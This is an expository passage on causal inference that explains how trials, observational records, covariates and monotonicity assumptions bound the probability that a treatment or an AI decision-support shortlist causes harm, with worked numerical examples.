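Some trials do settle the ranking. Let p_0 = 0.5, p_a = 0.2 and p_b = 0.8, so that the sum p_0 − p_a + p_b is 1.1. Action a then harms between 30 and 50 patients per hundred, and b harms between 0 and 20. Action a therefore harms at least 10 more patients per hundred than b, whatever the mechanism.

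If p_a rises to 0.4, the sum falls to 0.9. Action a still lowers survival by 10 percentage points and b still raises it by 30, yet b could do more harm, although most people would guess the opposite. Action a could harm as few as 10 patients per hundred, and b as many as 20. In one population that fits these figures, b does twice as much harm as a even though twice as many patients survive on it. Of every hundred patients, a kills ten who would have lived untreated and saves nobody, while b kills twenty such patients and saves all fifty whom the disease would have killed.

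The condition can be written as p_b − p_a > 1 − p_0, which means that b's success rate must exceed a's by more than the share of patients who would die untreated. An experiment can therefore prove that a is more harmful only when a also has the lower success rate, and someone who ranks actions by success rate alone would already have put a below b. Considering harm might change a decision only when the more harmful action has an equal or higher success rate, and in those cases survival counts can never prove that it is more harmful. For example, the version of treatment 2 with a 15% allergy rate had a higher survival rate than treatment 1 but still did more harm.

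If the three success rates were independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a would be provably more harmful in one sixth of cases, b in another sixth, and the ranking would stay open in the remaining two thirds. Outcome data probably settle the ranking even less often for real treatments, because a is provably more harmful only if it lowers survival below the untreated rate by more than the share of patients who die on b, and few treatments in use lower survival that much.

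### What "almost always" means

Even experiments with more variables and every conceivable intervention would almost never determine every counterfactual probability, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their *causal hierarchy theorem*. They say that counterfactuals collapse to experiments, relative to a given structural causal model, if every model that agrees with it about all possible experiments also agrees with it about all counterfactual probabilities. An investigator could then calculate the amount of harm from any model that fitted all the experiments. According to the theorem, this collapse occurs for almost no structural causal model. Similarly, there is almost no model for which observational data would determine the results of all experiments.

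In the theorem, "almost" means that the models where any collapse occurs have *Lebesgue measure* zero, which is the general form of having no length, area or volume. Bareinboim and colleagues count two models as the same if they agree on every counterfactual probability. Because the models have finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, there are finitely many of these probabilities, and each class of equivalent models is a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. If someone drew a model at random from this space, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

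In the two-by-two table, the shares of the four groups add up to 1, so each population is a point in a tetrahedron whose corners are the populations consisting of a single group. A trial fixes the harm exactly only if p_0 or p_a is 0 or 1, and those populations lie along four of the six edges, which have no volume.

Exceptions are therefore possible, and Bareinboim and colleagues give one. A coin flip sets X to 0 or 1, and Y always equals X. If X is treatment and Y is survival, everyone lives with treatment and dies without it, and every model that fits the experiments gives the same counterfactuals. Engineers build many devices to behave this way. A smooth distribution over models gives such devices zero probability, but real mechanisms need not follow a smooth distribution, so it would be wrong to say that experiments never settle counterfactuals.

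There is another reason to say "not typically" when the question is which action harms more. Under the theorem, almost every model has *some* counterfactual question that stays open after all experiments, but other such questions may be settled. With success rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, for example, an experiment leaves both amounts of harm unknown but still shows which is larger, and the set of such cases has positive volume. Showing that a ranking is open therefore requires checking the condition on the three rates, because the theorem alone isn't enough.

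In their proof, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival to the true model. In outline, they take two states of the hidden inputs that give different values to some potential outcome, and swap those values with a small probability, in a way that leaves the result of every experiment unchanged. A rival can also be very different from the true model. Suppose that the recovery rate is 50% with or without a treatment, so that the treatment has no average effect, and that patients who don't recover die. The treatment might affect nobody, or it might save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have recovered. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first model, but would have lived without it in the second. Who or what is to blame for the death therefore depends on which model is true, but every experiment on treatment and recovery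 has the same result in both.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on volume. They call a hypothesis experimentally verifiable if some sequence of tests accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true, while keeping the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. To make verification as easy as possible, they let the investigator sample from every conceivable experiment at each step. They prove that the experimental results that would settle all counterfactuals form a *meager* set, which is negligible in the topological sense and contains no verifiable hypothesis.

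Their result also covers harm, under the name "converse probability of necessity and sufficiency", the probability that Y_0 = 1 and Y_a = 0. Suppose the action comes first in the causal order. Suppose also that, among the people who would choose a particular one of the two actions if left to themselves, some but not all would have the bad outcome under that action, and likewise under the other. Then for every such model there is another that gives the same results in all experiments but a different amount of harm.

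Experiments cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let us infer quantities such as counterfactual harm from experiments and observation in general. For example, assuming that a drug never harms anyone would fix its harm at zero. A trial can refute this assumption by showing that the drug lowers survival, but no trial can confirm it. Anyone who claims to have measured counterfactual harm from outcomes alone has therefore relied on an assumption that those outcomes couldn't verify.

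### Which counterfactuals experiments can answer

Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer than the one about harm. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a procedure for determining which questions are answerable. The investigator supplies the question and a *causal diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and marks the pairs that share a hidden cause. The diagram contains no equations, so it requires much less knowledge than a full structural causal model.

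The procedure first draws one copy of the diagram for each hypothetical situation in the question. All the copies share the same hidden inputs, since they describe the same patient. Next it merges variables that must be identical across copies, such as the patient's blood pressure before treatment. It then splits the merged diagram into clusters of variables that hidden inputs link. If the question is consistent about the actions that affect each cluster, some experiment gives each cluster's probability, and the procedure combines these probabilities into a formula. If an action has two different values within one cluster, either because both are set or because one is set and the other is observed, the procedure reports failure.

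Shpitser and Pearl prove that the procedure is complete. Whenever it fails, there are two models with the same diagram and the same results in every possible experiment, but different answers to the question. Any method that succeeds where this one fails must therefore use assumptions beyond the diagram.

If the action affects the outcome at all, no causal diagram is enough by itself to identify the harm from experiments. Y_0 and Y_a share all their hidden inputs, but the action that directly affects them takes a different value for each, and this conflict prevents identification. Adding detail to the diagram doesn't help. For example, if the drug acts only through its concentration in the blood, the same conflict appears at the concentration, and Shpitser and Pearl show that such a failure carries over to whatever lies downstream.

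Some counterfactual questions can be answered from data. One is what share of the untreated patients would have survived with treatment. Answering it requires only one potential outcome for a group we can identify from the records, so we don't need to pair each patient's two outcomes. When there are only two possible actions, we can get the answer from an experiment and ordinary records, whatever the diagram. About 5% of the untreated patients would have survived with the blood-pressure drug, while 32% in fact survived without it. With more than two possible doses, we can get the answer this way only if the diagram has a suitable structure.

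The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that statisticians should do without counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that we have to take counterfactuals seriously to find out which are testable and what further assumptions would make the rest testable. They note that experiments identify every counterfactual in a linear model, where a treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome and so harms everybody or nobody. Their reply works against a blanket ban on counterfactuals, but Dawid's worry still largely applies to harm. Harm isn't testable without further assumptions, and few people would believe that a drug affects all patients equally.

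### Computing the bounds in larger problems

When a question fails the test, we can still look for sharp bounds. The two-by-two table gives them for one treatment and a good-or-bad outcome. Li and Pearl extend the theory to more than two treatments and outcomes in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*.

When two actions are compared on a numerical outcome, sorting the outcomes gives the smallest and largest average harm consistent with the data. Suppose a third of untreated patients live for 2 years, a third for 4 and a third for 6, while patients on a drug live for 3, 5 or 7 years in the same proportions. A trial can't show whether the drug preserves or reverses the order in which patients would die. If it preserves the order, each patient gains a year and the harm is zero. If it reverses the order, those who would have lived for 6 years without the drug live for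 only 3, and the harm averages one year across all patients.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) give a more general method for problems with intermediate variables, hidden causes and several data sets in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*. It works for any causal diagram whose observed variables take finitely many values, and for any mix of experimental and observational data. They prove that it is enough to search models whose hidden inputs have a limited number of states, because these models can reproduce every counterfactual distribution that the diagram allows. This makes the search manageable even when the true hidden inputs are continuous or their form is unknown.

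These states are familiar in a simple trial. A patient's hidden traits matter only through the rule they set for which outcome follows each action. Two actions and two outcomes allow four rules, which correspond to the always survivors, responders, harmed and never survivors. Three actions allow eight. Balke and Pearl had already shown in 1994 that 16 states are enough for a trial in which patients can refuse the treatment offered, because a patient's choice can depend on the offer in four ways and survival can depend on the treatment taken in four ways.

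The investigator then treats the probabilities of the states as unknowns and looks for the smallest and largest harm consistent with the model and the data. For the two-by-two table, this is the subtraction we began with. If the diagram has several independent hidden inputs, their probabilities multiply, and the task becomes a *polynomial program*, an optimisation problem whose formulas contain products of the unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove that its solutions are the sharp bounds.

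The time needed to compute the bounds exactly can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A drug with ten possible doses and five grades of outcome has 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide algorithms that approximate the bounds by random sampling, which makes the method practical for more problems. But even an exact solution gives only an interval for each action, and if the intervals for two actions overlap, more computing won't show which action is more harmful.

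### Records without an experiment

Observational records are a weaker basis than experiments for ranking actions by harm if hidden causes may have influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. They don't even settle the success rates. Bareinboim and colleagues describe records in which half the patients took a treatment and half of each group recovered. The treatment may do nothing, or it may raise recovery to 75% if everyone takes it. Experimental data can settle counterfactuals in rare cases, but there are no such exceptions when inferring experimental results from observations. For every structural causal model, some other model fits the same observations but implies a different result for some experiment.

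Suppose each patient either took treatment *a* or went untreated, and the harm of *a* is the share of patients who would die with it but live without it. Patients who took *a* and lived are not among the harmed, and neither are those who went untreated and died. Patients who took *a* and died might have lived without it, and those who went untreated and lived might have died on it. The harm can therefore be anything from zero to the combined share of these last two groups.

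The lower limit on harm is zero whatever the records contain, because however strongly a treatment is associated with death, a hidden cause could be responsible for both, and the treatment might affect nobody. So without further assumptions, records cannot prove that an action does any harm, let alone more harm than another.

The upper limit can still be useful. In the records for the blood-pressure drug, 22.7% of patients went untreated and lived, and 7.5% took the drug and died, so the harm is at most 30.2%. A trial of the same drug would give an upper limit of 40%. The limit from the records is tighter because the doctors' choices depended on which patients were likely to do well on the drug, and random assignment discards that information. An investigator who has both a trial and the records can therefore narrow the interval further than with either alone.

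## What observational data add to an experiment

A trial of the blood-pressure drug shows that it harms between 15% and 40% of patients, and the hospital's records show that it harms at most 30.2%. The overlap of these ranges is 15% to 30.2%. Analysing the two datasets jointly raises the lower limit to 19.2%, because it also compares how patients fare when a doctor chooses their treatment with how they fare when it is assigned at random.

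### What a coin toss hides

In an experiment, treatment is assigned at random, regardless of what patients and doctors would have chosen. Their choices may depend on things nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient felt or how a relative reacted to the same drug. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that people's whims are proxies for hidden factors of this kind, which may also affect how people respond to treatment.

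Their simplest example is a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Now suppose a survey of the same population, where patients chose whether to take the drug, finds that everyone survives. If the drug did nothing, 10% would have died whatever they chose. So the drug must save some people and kill others, and the patients must somehow have known which group they were in.

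A different survey could rule out any effect. Suppose everyone who took the drug died and everyone who avoided it lived. A person whom the drug saves must live with it and die without it, and nobody in the survey fits that description. The drug therefore saves nobody, and since its average effect in the trial is zero, it kills nobody either. The people who took it and died would have died anyway.

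*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) points out that observational records add nothing to a trial if people's choices are unrelated to how they would respond. The records are useful here because of *confounding*, the influence of hidden causes on both choice and outcome, which is also the usual reason for distrusting observational data.

### The combined bounds

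Let q be the share of people who live when everyone chooses freely, and let r be the upper limit on harm from the records alone. As before, r is the share who took action a and died plus the share who went untreated and lived. Tian and Pearl proved that the sharp bounds from a trial and records together are

max(0, p_0 − p_a, q − p_a, p_0 − q) ≤ H_a ≤ min(p_0, 1 − p_a, r, 1 − r + p_0 − p_a)

The first two terms on each side are the bounds from the trial alone, and the other terms depend on the records. Tian and Pearl derived the formula by linear programming, with eight unknown shares of the population, one for each combination of Y_0, Y_a and the person's choice. We can also derive it by splitting the population into *choosers*, who would take a if left to themselves, and *refusers*, who would not. Each arm of a trial contains both kinds of people, although nobody records which is which.

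In the blood-pressure example, the choosers are the patients whose doctors would prescribe the drug. Out of every hundred patients, 40 would live without the drug. Refusers go without it anyway, so the records show how many of these 40 are refusers, which is 22.7. The other 17.3 must be choosers. With the drug, 25 patients in a hundred would live. The records show that 21.5 of these are choosers, which leaves 3.5 refusers.

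Per hundred patients, the drug therefore raises the number of surviving choosers from 17.3 to 21.5, and would lower the number of surviving refusers from 22.7 to 3.5. It must harm at least 19.2 refusers, but may harm no choosers. The trial alone can show only the net loss of 15, because its results combine the gain among choosers with the loss among refusers.

Doing the same subtraction with letters gives the lower bound as a sum of two parts:

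H_a ≥ max(0, p_0 − q) + max(0, q − p_a)

Tian and Pearl's lower bound, the largest of four terms, always equals the least possible harm to choosers plus the least possible harm to refusers. Their upper bound is likewise the most possible harm to choosers plus the most possible harm to refusers.

Sarvet and Stensrud also explain the lower bound by thinking of free choice as a policy, like treating everybody or treating nobody. If free choice saves more people than treating everybody, the difference must come from people who survive untreated but would have been killed by the treatment. A trial lets us compare treating everybody only with treating nobody or with random mixtures of the two. The records let us also compare it with free choice, the policy people actually followed.

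Tian and Pearl's formula covers one treatment and a good-or-bad outcome. Shu and Li prove sharp bounds in closed form for any number of treatments and outcomes.

### A drug with the same trial results in men and women

Mueller and Pearl's main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 490 of 1,000 men survive with the drug and 210 of 1,000 survive without it. The women's results are almost identical, at 489 and 210. A survey after the drug's approval covers 2,000 men who choose for themselves whether to take it. Of the 1,400 who take it, 980 survive, and of the 600 who don't, 420 survive, so the survival rate is 70% in both groups.

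For men, then, p_a = 0.49 and p_0 = 0.21. The shares of all men in the survey are:

| | Lived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Went without | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Adding the first column gives q = 0.70. Adding the men who took the drug and died to those who went without and lived gives r = 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. The four lower terms are

- 0
- p_0 − p_a = 0.21 − 0.49 = −0.28
- q − p_a = 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21
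- p_0 − q = 0.21 − 0.70 = −0.49

and the four upper terms are

- p_0 = 0.21
- 1 − p_a = 0.51
- r = 0.42
- 1 − r + p_0 − p_a = 0.58 − 0.28 = 0.30

The lower and upper bounds on the probability of harm are both 0.21, so exactly 21 of every 100 men would die with the drug but live without it. With the trial data alone, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 21, and with the survey data alone, anywhere from 0 to 42. The drug saves 28 more men per 100 than it kills, so it saves 49. The other 30 would die with or without it.

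Women take the drug as often as men do, but only 27% of those who take it survive, against 70% of those who don't. Mueller and Pearl suggest that many of the women who took it were already at an advanced stage of the disease. For women, r = 0.511 + 0.21 = 0.721, and the last term of the upper bound is 0.279 + 0.21 − 0.489 = 0, so the drug harms no women, even though the survey alone makes it look far more dangerous for them than for men.

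Mueller and Pearl conclude that women can take the drug without hesitation, while men face a serious risk. They recommend looking for a marker, perhaps genetic, that identifies the men whom the drug would kill. Withholding it from those men and giving it to the rest would raise men's survival to 70%. But 70% of the men in the survey survived without such a marker, because their own choices already separated the men whom the drug would save from those it would kill.

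### The same harm without counterfactuals

In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that Mueller and Pearl compared the two approaches unfairly, because they used people's choices in the counterfactual analysis but not in the interventionist one. A man's intended treatment, which the survey reveals, is a feature like any other. The interventionist definition of harm, a lower expected outcome in an identifiable group, should therefore apply to choosers and refusers separately.

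We can find the missing rates with the subtraction we used for the blood-pressure drug. Without the drug, 21% of all men would live, and refusers who live make up that entire 21%, so no chooser would live without it. With the drug, 49% of all men would live, and choosers who live make up that entire 49%, so no refuser would live with it. The same steps work for women.

| Group | Share of that sex | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Effect on the death rate |
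|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it | 70% | 70% | 0% | −0.70 |
| Men who would refuse it | 30% | 0% | 70% | +0.70 |
| Women who would take it | 70% | 27% | 0% | −0.27 |
| Women who would refuse it | 30% | 100% | 70% | −0.30 |

Every number in the table is an average outcome under a single action. The drug raises the death rate of male refusers by 70 percentage points, which is interventionist harm, and we found it without asking what would have happened to any particular man. The split also supports better advice than a 21% risk for men in general, because it shows that the drug does not harm men inclined to take it and that those inclined to refuse it should do so.

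The example illustrates Sarvet and Stensrud's theorem that the two analyses always detect harm in the same cases. The two-part lower bound shows why this holds for a trial with records. The bound is above zero only if the treatment lowers survival among choosers (p_0 > q) or would lower it among refusers (q > p_a).

They also show that records raise the trial's lower bound only if the treatment helps choosers on average and harms refusers, or the reverse. If it affects both groups in the same direction, the trial has no opposing effects to average together, so its lower bound stays the same. Records also help an interventionist choose better treatments in exactly these cases, because choosers and refusers then need different treatment.

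Using intentions in practice means asking people what they want before deciding for them. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) raises the problem that people have little reason to state a preference, or even form one, once an algorithm makes the decision.

### Why the answer was exact

The men's harm can be calculated exactly because, in the example, it is certain that every chooser would die without the drug and every refuser would die with it. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn prove that exact answers always depend on certainties like these. With a trial alone, an exact answer requires a certainty that they call "a most unusual state of affairs". With a trial and records, it requires that all choosers would have the same outcome under at least one of the two actions, and that the same is true of all refusers,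 though the action may differ between the groups.

This follows from bounding the two groups separately, since the total is exact only if the interval for each group has zero width.

Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that they adjusted the figures to get exact answers and that data usually give only a range. A small change to the figures is enough to produce a range. If 55% of men in the trial had survived with the drug instead of 49%, one in five of the men who refused the drug would have survived with it, and the harm would be between 15 and 21 per hundred men.

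Partial certainty can be enough to answer a question about someone who has died. In a legal example by Tian and Pearl, Mr A chose to take a painkiller and died, and the court has to decide whether the drug killed him. In a trial, 16 patients per thousand die with the drug and 14 without it. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 per thousand of the users die, compared with 28 per thousand of the non-users.

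Non-users make up half the population, so their deaths come to 14 per thousand of all patients. This equals the death rate in the trial's untreated group, so no user would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed Mr A. However, the trial alone puts the amount of harm in the population between 2 and 16 per thousand, and the records don't narrow that range, because the drug raises the death rate among both users and non-users.

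Tian and Pearl reach a less definite conclusion from the same data about Mr B, who has survived without the drug and is thinking of starting it. They can say only that his risk of dying is between 0.2% and 3.1%. Neither the 0.2% found among users nor the 1.6% found in the trial can be taken as his risk, because neither group resembles him.

### Detecting harm and ranking actions

Dawid and Senn call Pearl's approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud make a narrower claim. Mueller and Pearl's example can't refute that claim, because the table of average effects contains the same warning about men and also shows which men are at risk.

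But Mueller and Pearl want to do more than detect harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that Mueller and Pearl interpret "first do no harm" as giving the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. Someone who weighs the two this way needs to know how large each is.

Suppose that half of all patients survive untreated, and that a hospital studies two drugs, each against no treatment. When offered either drug, half the patients choose to take it. Choosers and refusers would do equally well untreated. Each drug raises choosers' survival from 50% to 80%, but drug a would lower refusers' survival to 40% and drug b would lower it to 30%. Analyses of average effects and of counterfactual harm both detect harm from both drugs. Drug b is worse by average effects, because giving it to refusers would cause 10 more deaths per hundred patients overall, compared with 5 for a. But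 the counterfactual harm is between 5 and 35 per hundred for a and between 10 and 35 for b. Because these ranges overlap, a may be the more harmful drug.

Observational data can sometimes settle such a ranking when a trial can't. Suppose a second drug for men had the same trial and survey results that the first drug had in women. The survival rates would be 49% for the first drug and 48.9% for the second, and each trial alone would be consistent with a harm of anywhere from 0 to 21 per hundred. With the surveys added, the harm is 21 per hundred for the first drug and 0 for the second. Together, the data prove that the drug with the slightly higher survival rate is more harmful, which survival counts from a trial can never do alone.

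This conclusion requires a separate survey for each drug, in which patients choose between that drug and no treatment. If they choose among both drugs and no treatment at once, the simple subtraction fails. The trial shows how many people would live on drug a, and the records show how many of these would have chosen a, but the rest include both people who would have chosen b and people who would have chosen no treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud's proof that the data identify each group's outcomes also assumes only two options.

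### The two data sets must describe the same people

Each subtraction takes a number in the records away from a number in the trial, which makes sense only if both describe the same population. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore require that the people in the trial have the same mix of potential outcomes and intentions as the people in the records, and that the people in the records received the treatment they intended to take. A person's outcome under a treatment must also be the same whether they chose it or were assigned it at random. To use the results for later patients, we have to assume that none of this changes over time.

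Mueller and Pearl write that even a "sloppy and uncontrolled" observational study gives a deeper view of a treatment. That is fair if it means that the study need not adjust for the reasons behind people's choices, but surveying a different population from the trial's would invalidate the calculation. They admit that real trials often don't match the wider population. Trials select patients by strict health criteria and require their consent, and taking part creates fears and expectations that can affect the response. For these reasons, they say, trialists report only the difference between the two arms.

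If that difference is all that carries over to the survey, most of the result for men disappears. Suppose the drug adds 28 percentage points to survival among the men in the survey, as it did in the trial, but we no longer assume that their untreated survival rate is 21%. The survey is compatible with any rate from 21% to 51%, and the harm can then be anything from 0 to 30 per hundred.

Some mismatches between the populations are detectable. Tian and Pearl note that p_a can't be lower than the share of the population who took a and lived, or higher than one minus the share who took it and died. Given the survey of men, p_a must therefore be between 0.49 and 0.79, and the trial's 0.49 is at the lower limit. In a real trial with 1,000 men on the drug, chance could easily produce 47% survival, and the subtraction would then give a negative number of surviving refusers. Passing this check doesn't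 prove that the populations match, since two different populations can produce compatible figures.

An investigator can avoid mismatched populations by collecting both kinds of data in one study. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) describes *preference designs*, which randomly assign some people to a treatment and let others choose. One such experiment, on the effects of partisan media, had 7,298 participants. Because chance decides who gets to choose, the two groups differ only by sampling error. The investigator still has to assume that choosing a treatment doesn't change the outcome, for example because people are pleased to get what they wanted. Even then, the design identifies only the average effects among people who would choose the treatment and among those who would refuse it, so the investigator can usually only place the harm within an interval.

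## Assumptions and designs that settle the comparison

People's choices narrow the bounds on harm because they carry information about how each person would respond. Investigators can often collect such information directly by recording *covariates*, features measured before treatment such as age, blood pressure or genotype.

### Sorting patients into groups

Suppose a blood test divides patients into two equal groups, and a trial reports survival in each group separately.

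| | No treatment | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The bottom row matches the opening example, so without the blood test each action might harm anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per hundred. With the test, we know the harm is exactly 0 for a and 0.2 for b. Everyone in group 1 would live untreated, so every death in that group under b is a harm, and 20% of all patients die this way. Nobody in group 2 would live untreated, so neither action can harm them.

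A less accurate test can still show which action is more harmful. If 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 survive untreated, the harm is between 0 and 5 per hundred for a and between 15 and 20 for b. These ranges don't overlap, so b is certainly more harmful, even though the two actions have the same overall survival rate.

The general method is to calculate the bounds within each group and average them. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that the result is sharp:

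E[max(0, p_0(X) − p_a(X))] ≤ H_a ≤ E[min(p_0(X), 1 − p_a(X))]

Here X stands for a patient's covariates, and p_a(X) is the success rate under action a among patients with those covariates. The two ends meet only if, in almost every such group, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. In a randomized trial, this method needs no assumption about how a patient's two outcomes are related. With observational records, the investigator must assume that the covariates account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and cannot confirm this from the records.

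The lower bound adds up the losses in the groups where treatment lowers average survival, so it measures interventionist harm. Dividing patients into many small groups risks error, because some groups will do worse on the treatment by chance. Kallus therefore uses one part of the data to decide which patients seem to lose from the treatment and another to measure how much they lose. A poor choice of patients weakens the bound but doesn't make it false, since the net loss in any set of patients can't exceed the number of them whom the treatment harms.

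### Job seekers, schoolchildren and borrowers

Kallus tested the method on an experiment with unemployed people in France. The experiment compared standard benefits alone with added counselling from either a public or a private provider, and measured whether each person found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work, so the overall success rates were compatible with the move harming no one.

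Once Kallus took the job seekers' characteristics into account, the lower bound for that change rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The same happened for a change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Each of these changes must therefore leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. The lower bounds were only a few percentage points, but the upper bounds were roughly a quarter of all job seekers. Relative to standard benefits, the ranges for public and private counselling overlap almost completely, so the study shows that both do some harm but not which does more.

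In *The Probability of Tiered Benefit*, de Aguas, Krumscheid and colleagues (2025) used the records of 9,352 Norwegian children diagnosed with ADHD to study how medication affects the tier a child reaches in a national eighth-grade numeracy test. Medication counts as harming a child if the child would have reached a higher tier without it. Among girls, it might benefit as few as 8% and harm as many as 33%. Among children who had scored poorly in fifth grade, it might harm up to 46% or benefit up to 58%. The smallest possible benefit did not exceed the greatest possible harm in any group, so the data don't support a clear recommendation.

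Those intervals may be wider than necessary, although de Aguas and colleagues describe their bounds as sharp. For each tier that children would reach without medication, they find the smallest share of children who could benefit, then add these shares. Suppose that 40%, 40% and 20% of children would reach tiers 1, 2 and 3 without medication, and 10%, 30% and 60% with it. Their formula then implies that at least 30% of children benefit. But 80% would miss tier 3 without medication and only 40% with it, so at least 40% must benefit.

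Covariates that barely predict the outcome do little to settle the comparison. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) adjusts for the branch and the day of the week, and finds only that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefit from structured payments.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends covariate bounds to the separate routes by which an action does harm, so an investigator could bound direct harm as well as total harm. This also requires that, among people with the same covariates, no hidden cause affects both the intermediate step and the final outcome. Randomizing the treatment doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't randomize the intermediate step.

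### Assuming that nobody is worse off

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that an action never makes anyone worse off. It sets the harm to zero by assumption, so the benefit equals the difference in success rates. If we assume monotonicity for both treatments in the opening example, both have zero harm. If we assume it only for treatment 1, treatment 2 must be at least as harmful, whatever the trial results are.

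The French experiment refuted monotonicity by finding groups of job seekers for whom a change of service lowered the success rate. Even when no such group is found, larger benefits to some people in a group may outweigh harm to others. De Aguas and colleagues doubt that monotonicity holds for ADHD medication, because it can disturb sleep and reduce appetite, which might lower a child's test score.

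A more modest assumption is that anyone who would survive on a would also survive on b, for example because b is the same drug with a toxic impurity removed. Then a harms everyone whom b harms, so b can't be the more harmful action. This conclusion doesn't require either drug to be harmless. However, the assumption also implies that b's success rate is at least as high as a's, so we can't use it to show that the action with the better record does more harm.

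With more than two possible outcomes, monotonicity still implies zero harm but no longer determines how many people benefit. Suppose two children would reach tiers 1 and 2 without medication, and tiers 2 and 3 with it. Either both children move up one tier, or the child in tier 1 moves up two and the other stays in tier 2. Nobody is worse off in either case, but two children benefit in the first and only one in the second.

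### A narrower assumption for AI advice

A monotonicity assumption is more useful when it covers only part of what an action does. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) consider an AI system that gives an expert a shortlist of answers, from which the expert must choose. The default is for the expert to work alone. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone answers wrongly with the shortlist.

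If the correct answer isn't on the list, the expert is certain to be wrong, so the outcome is uncertain only when the list includes it. For those cases, Straitouri and colleagues assume *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that shortening a list without removing the correct answer never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The harm is then the share of cases in which the expert would be right alone but the list omits the correct answer. An investigator can count these cases before anyone uses the system, from experts' unaided answers and the lists the system would show.

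The system can do harm under this assumption, but the assumption is still untestable because it compares the answers one expert would give to the same question with two different lists. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider *interventional monotonicity*, which requires only that shortening the list in this way doesn't lower the share of experts who answer correctly. Investigators can test this by randomly assigning different lists to experts.

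The weaker assumption gives a range for the harm. The lower end is the earlier count, and the upper end adds the cases in which the expert would be wrong alone and the list includes the correct answer. When the correct answer is on the list, the average result doesn't get worse, so by the identity between benefit and harm, the harm in these cases can't exceed the benefit. Only experts who would be wrong alone can benefit, so the number of such experts limits the harm.

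Straitouri and colleagues tested their method with data from people who assigned distorted photographs to 16 categories. In one data set, 145 people made 32,431 predictions unaided. In the other, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions from shortlists. The researchers used a tenth of the photographs to find list settings that would keep the harm below a chosen limit, then checked those settings on the rest. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

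On the most distorted photographs analysed, people working alone were right 77% of the time, and the five AI classifiers were right 69% to 85% of the time. The systems always did some harm unless the list contained all 16 categories. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%.

These harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity. Even if that assumption is false, they are valid lower bounds, because they count only cases in which the person would have been right without the list and the list leaves out the correct answer, making it impossible to choose. The most accurate settings therefore break the 1% limit whether or not monotonicity holds, but showing that another setting stays within the limit requires the assumption. Under the assumption that investigators can test, Straitouri and colleagues often found a large gap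 between the lower and upper bounds.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) later changed the task so that more can be observed. The person proposes a shortlist and the AI then revises it. Harm now means that the AI removes a correct answer from the person's list. Both lists are recorded, so an investigator can count such cases once the correct answers are known. But this measures damage to the list, and what the person would finally have decided without the AI's revision is still unobserved.

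*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the method to conversations with several rounds, where the AI's earlier revisions influence the person's later lists, so those lists no longer show what the person would have proposed without the AI.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) instead assumes that a correct AI prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Researchers can test this in cases where two AI models disagree and one of them is right. If people do worse on average with the correct model, the assumption is false, but a better average does not prove the assumption because some individuals may still do worse.

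### Linking the two outcomes by assumption

Another way to get an exact figure is to assume that, for every treatment, a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of the outcome without it, as the opening example assumed for treatment 2. The harm is then p_0(1 − p_a), which is 0.1 for both treatments in that example. This figure is wrong for treatment 1, which harms nobody, and the error cannot be detected from the survival counts.

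Another drawback of assuming independence is that it settles every comparison of harm by success rate alone. For a given p_0, the formula always assigns less harm to the action with the higher success rate.

*Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) makes the less demanding assumption that the two outcomes are independent among people with the same covariates. This is correct if the covariates include everything that links a person's two outcomes. An unmeasured trait that affects both outcomes, such as general frailty, would make the assumption false without leaving any sign in the trial data.

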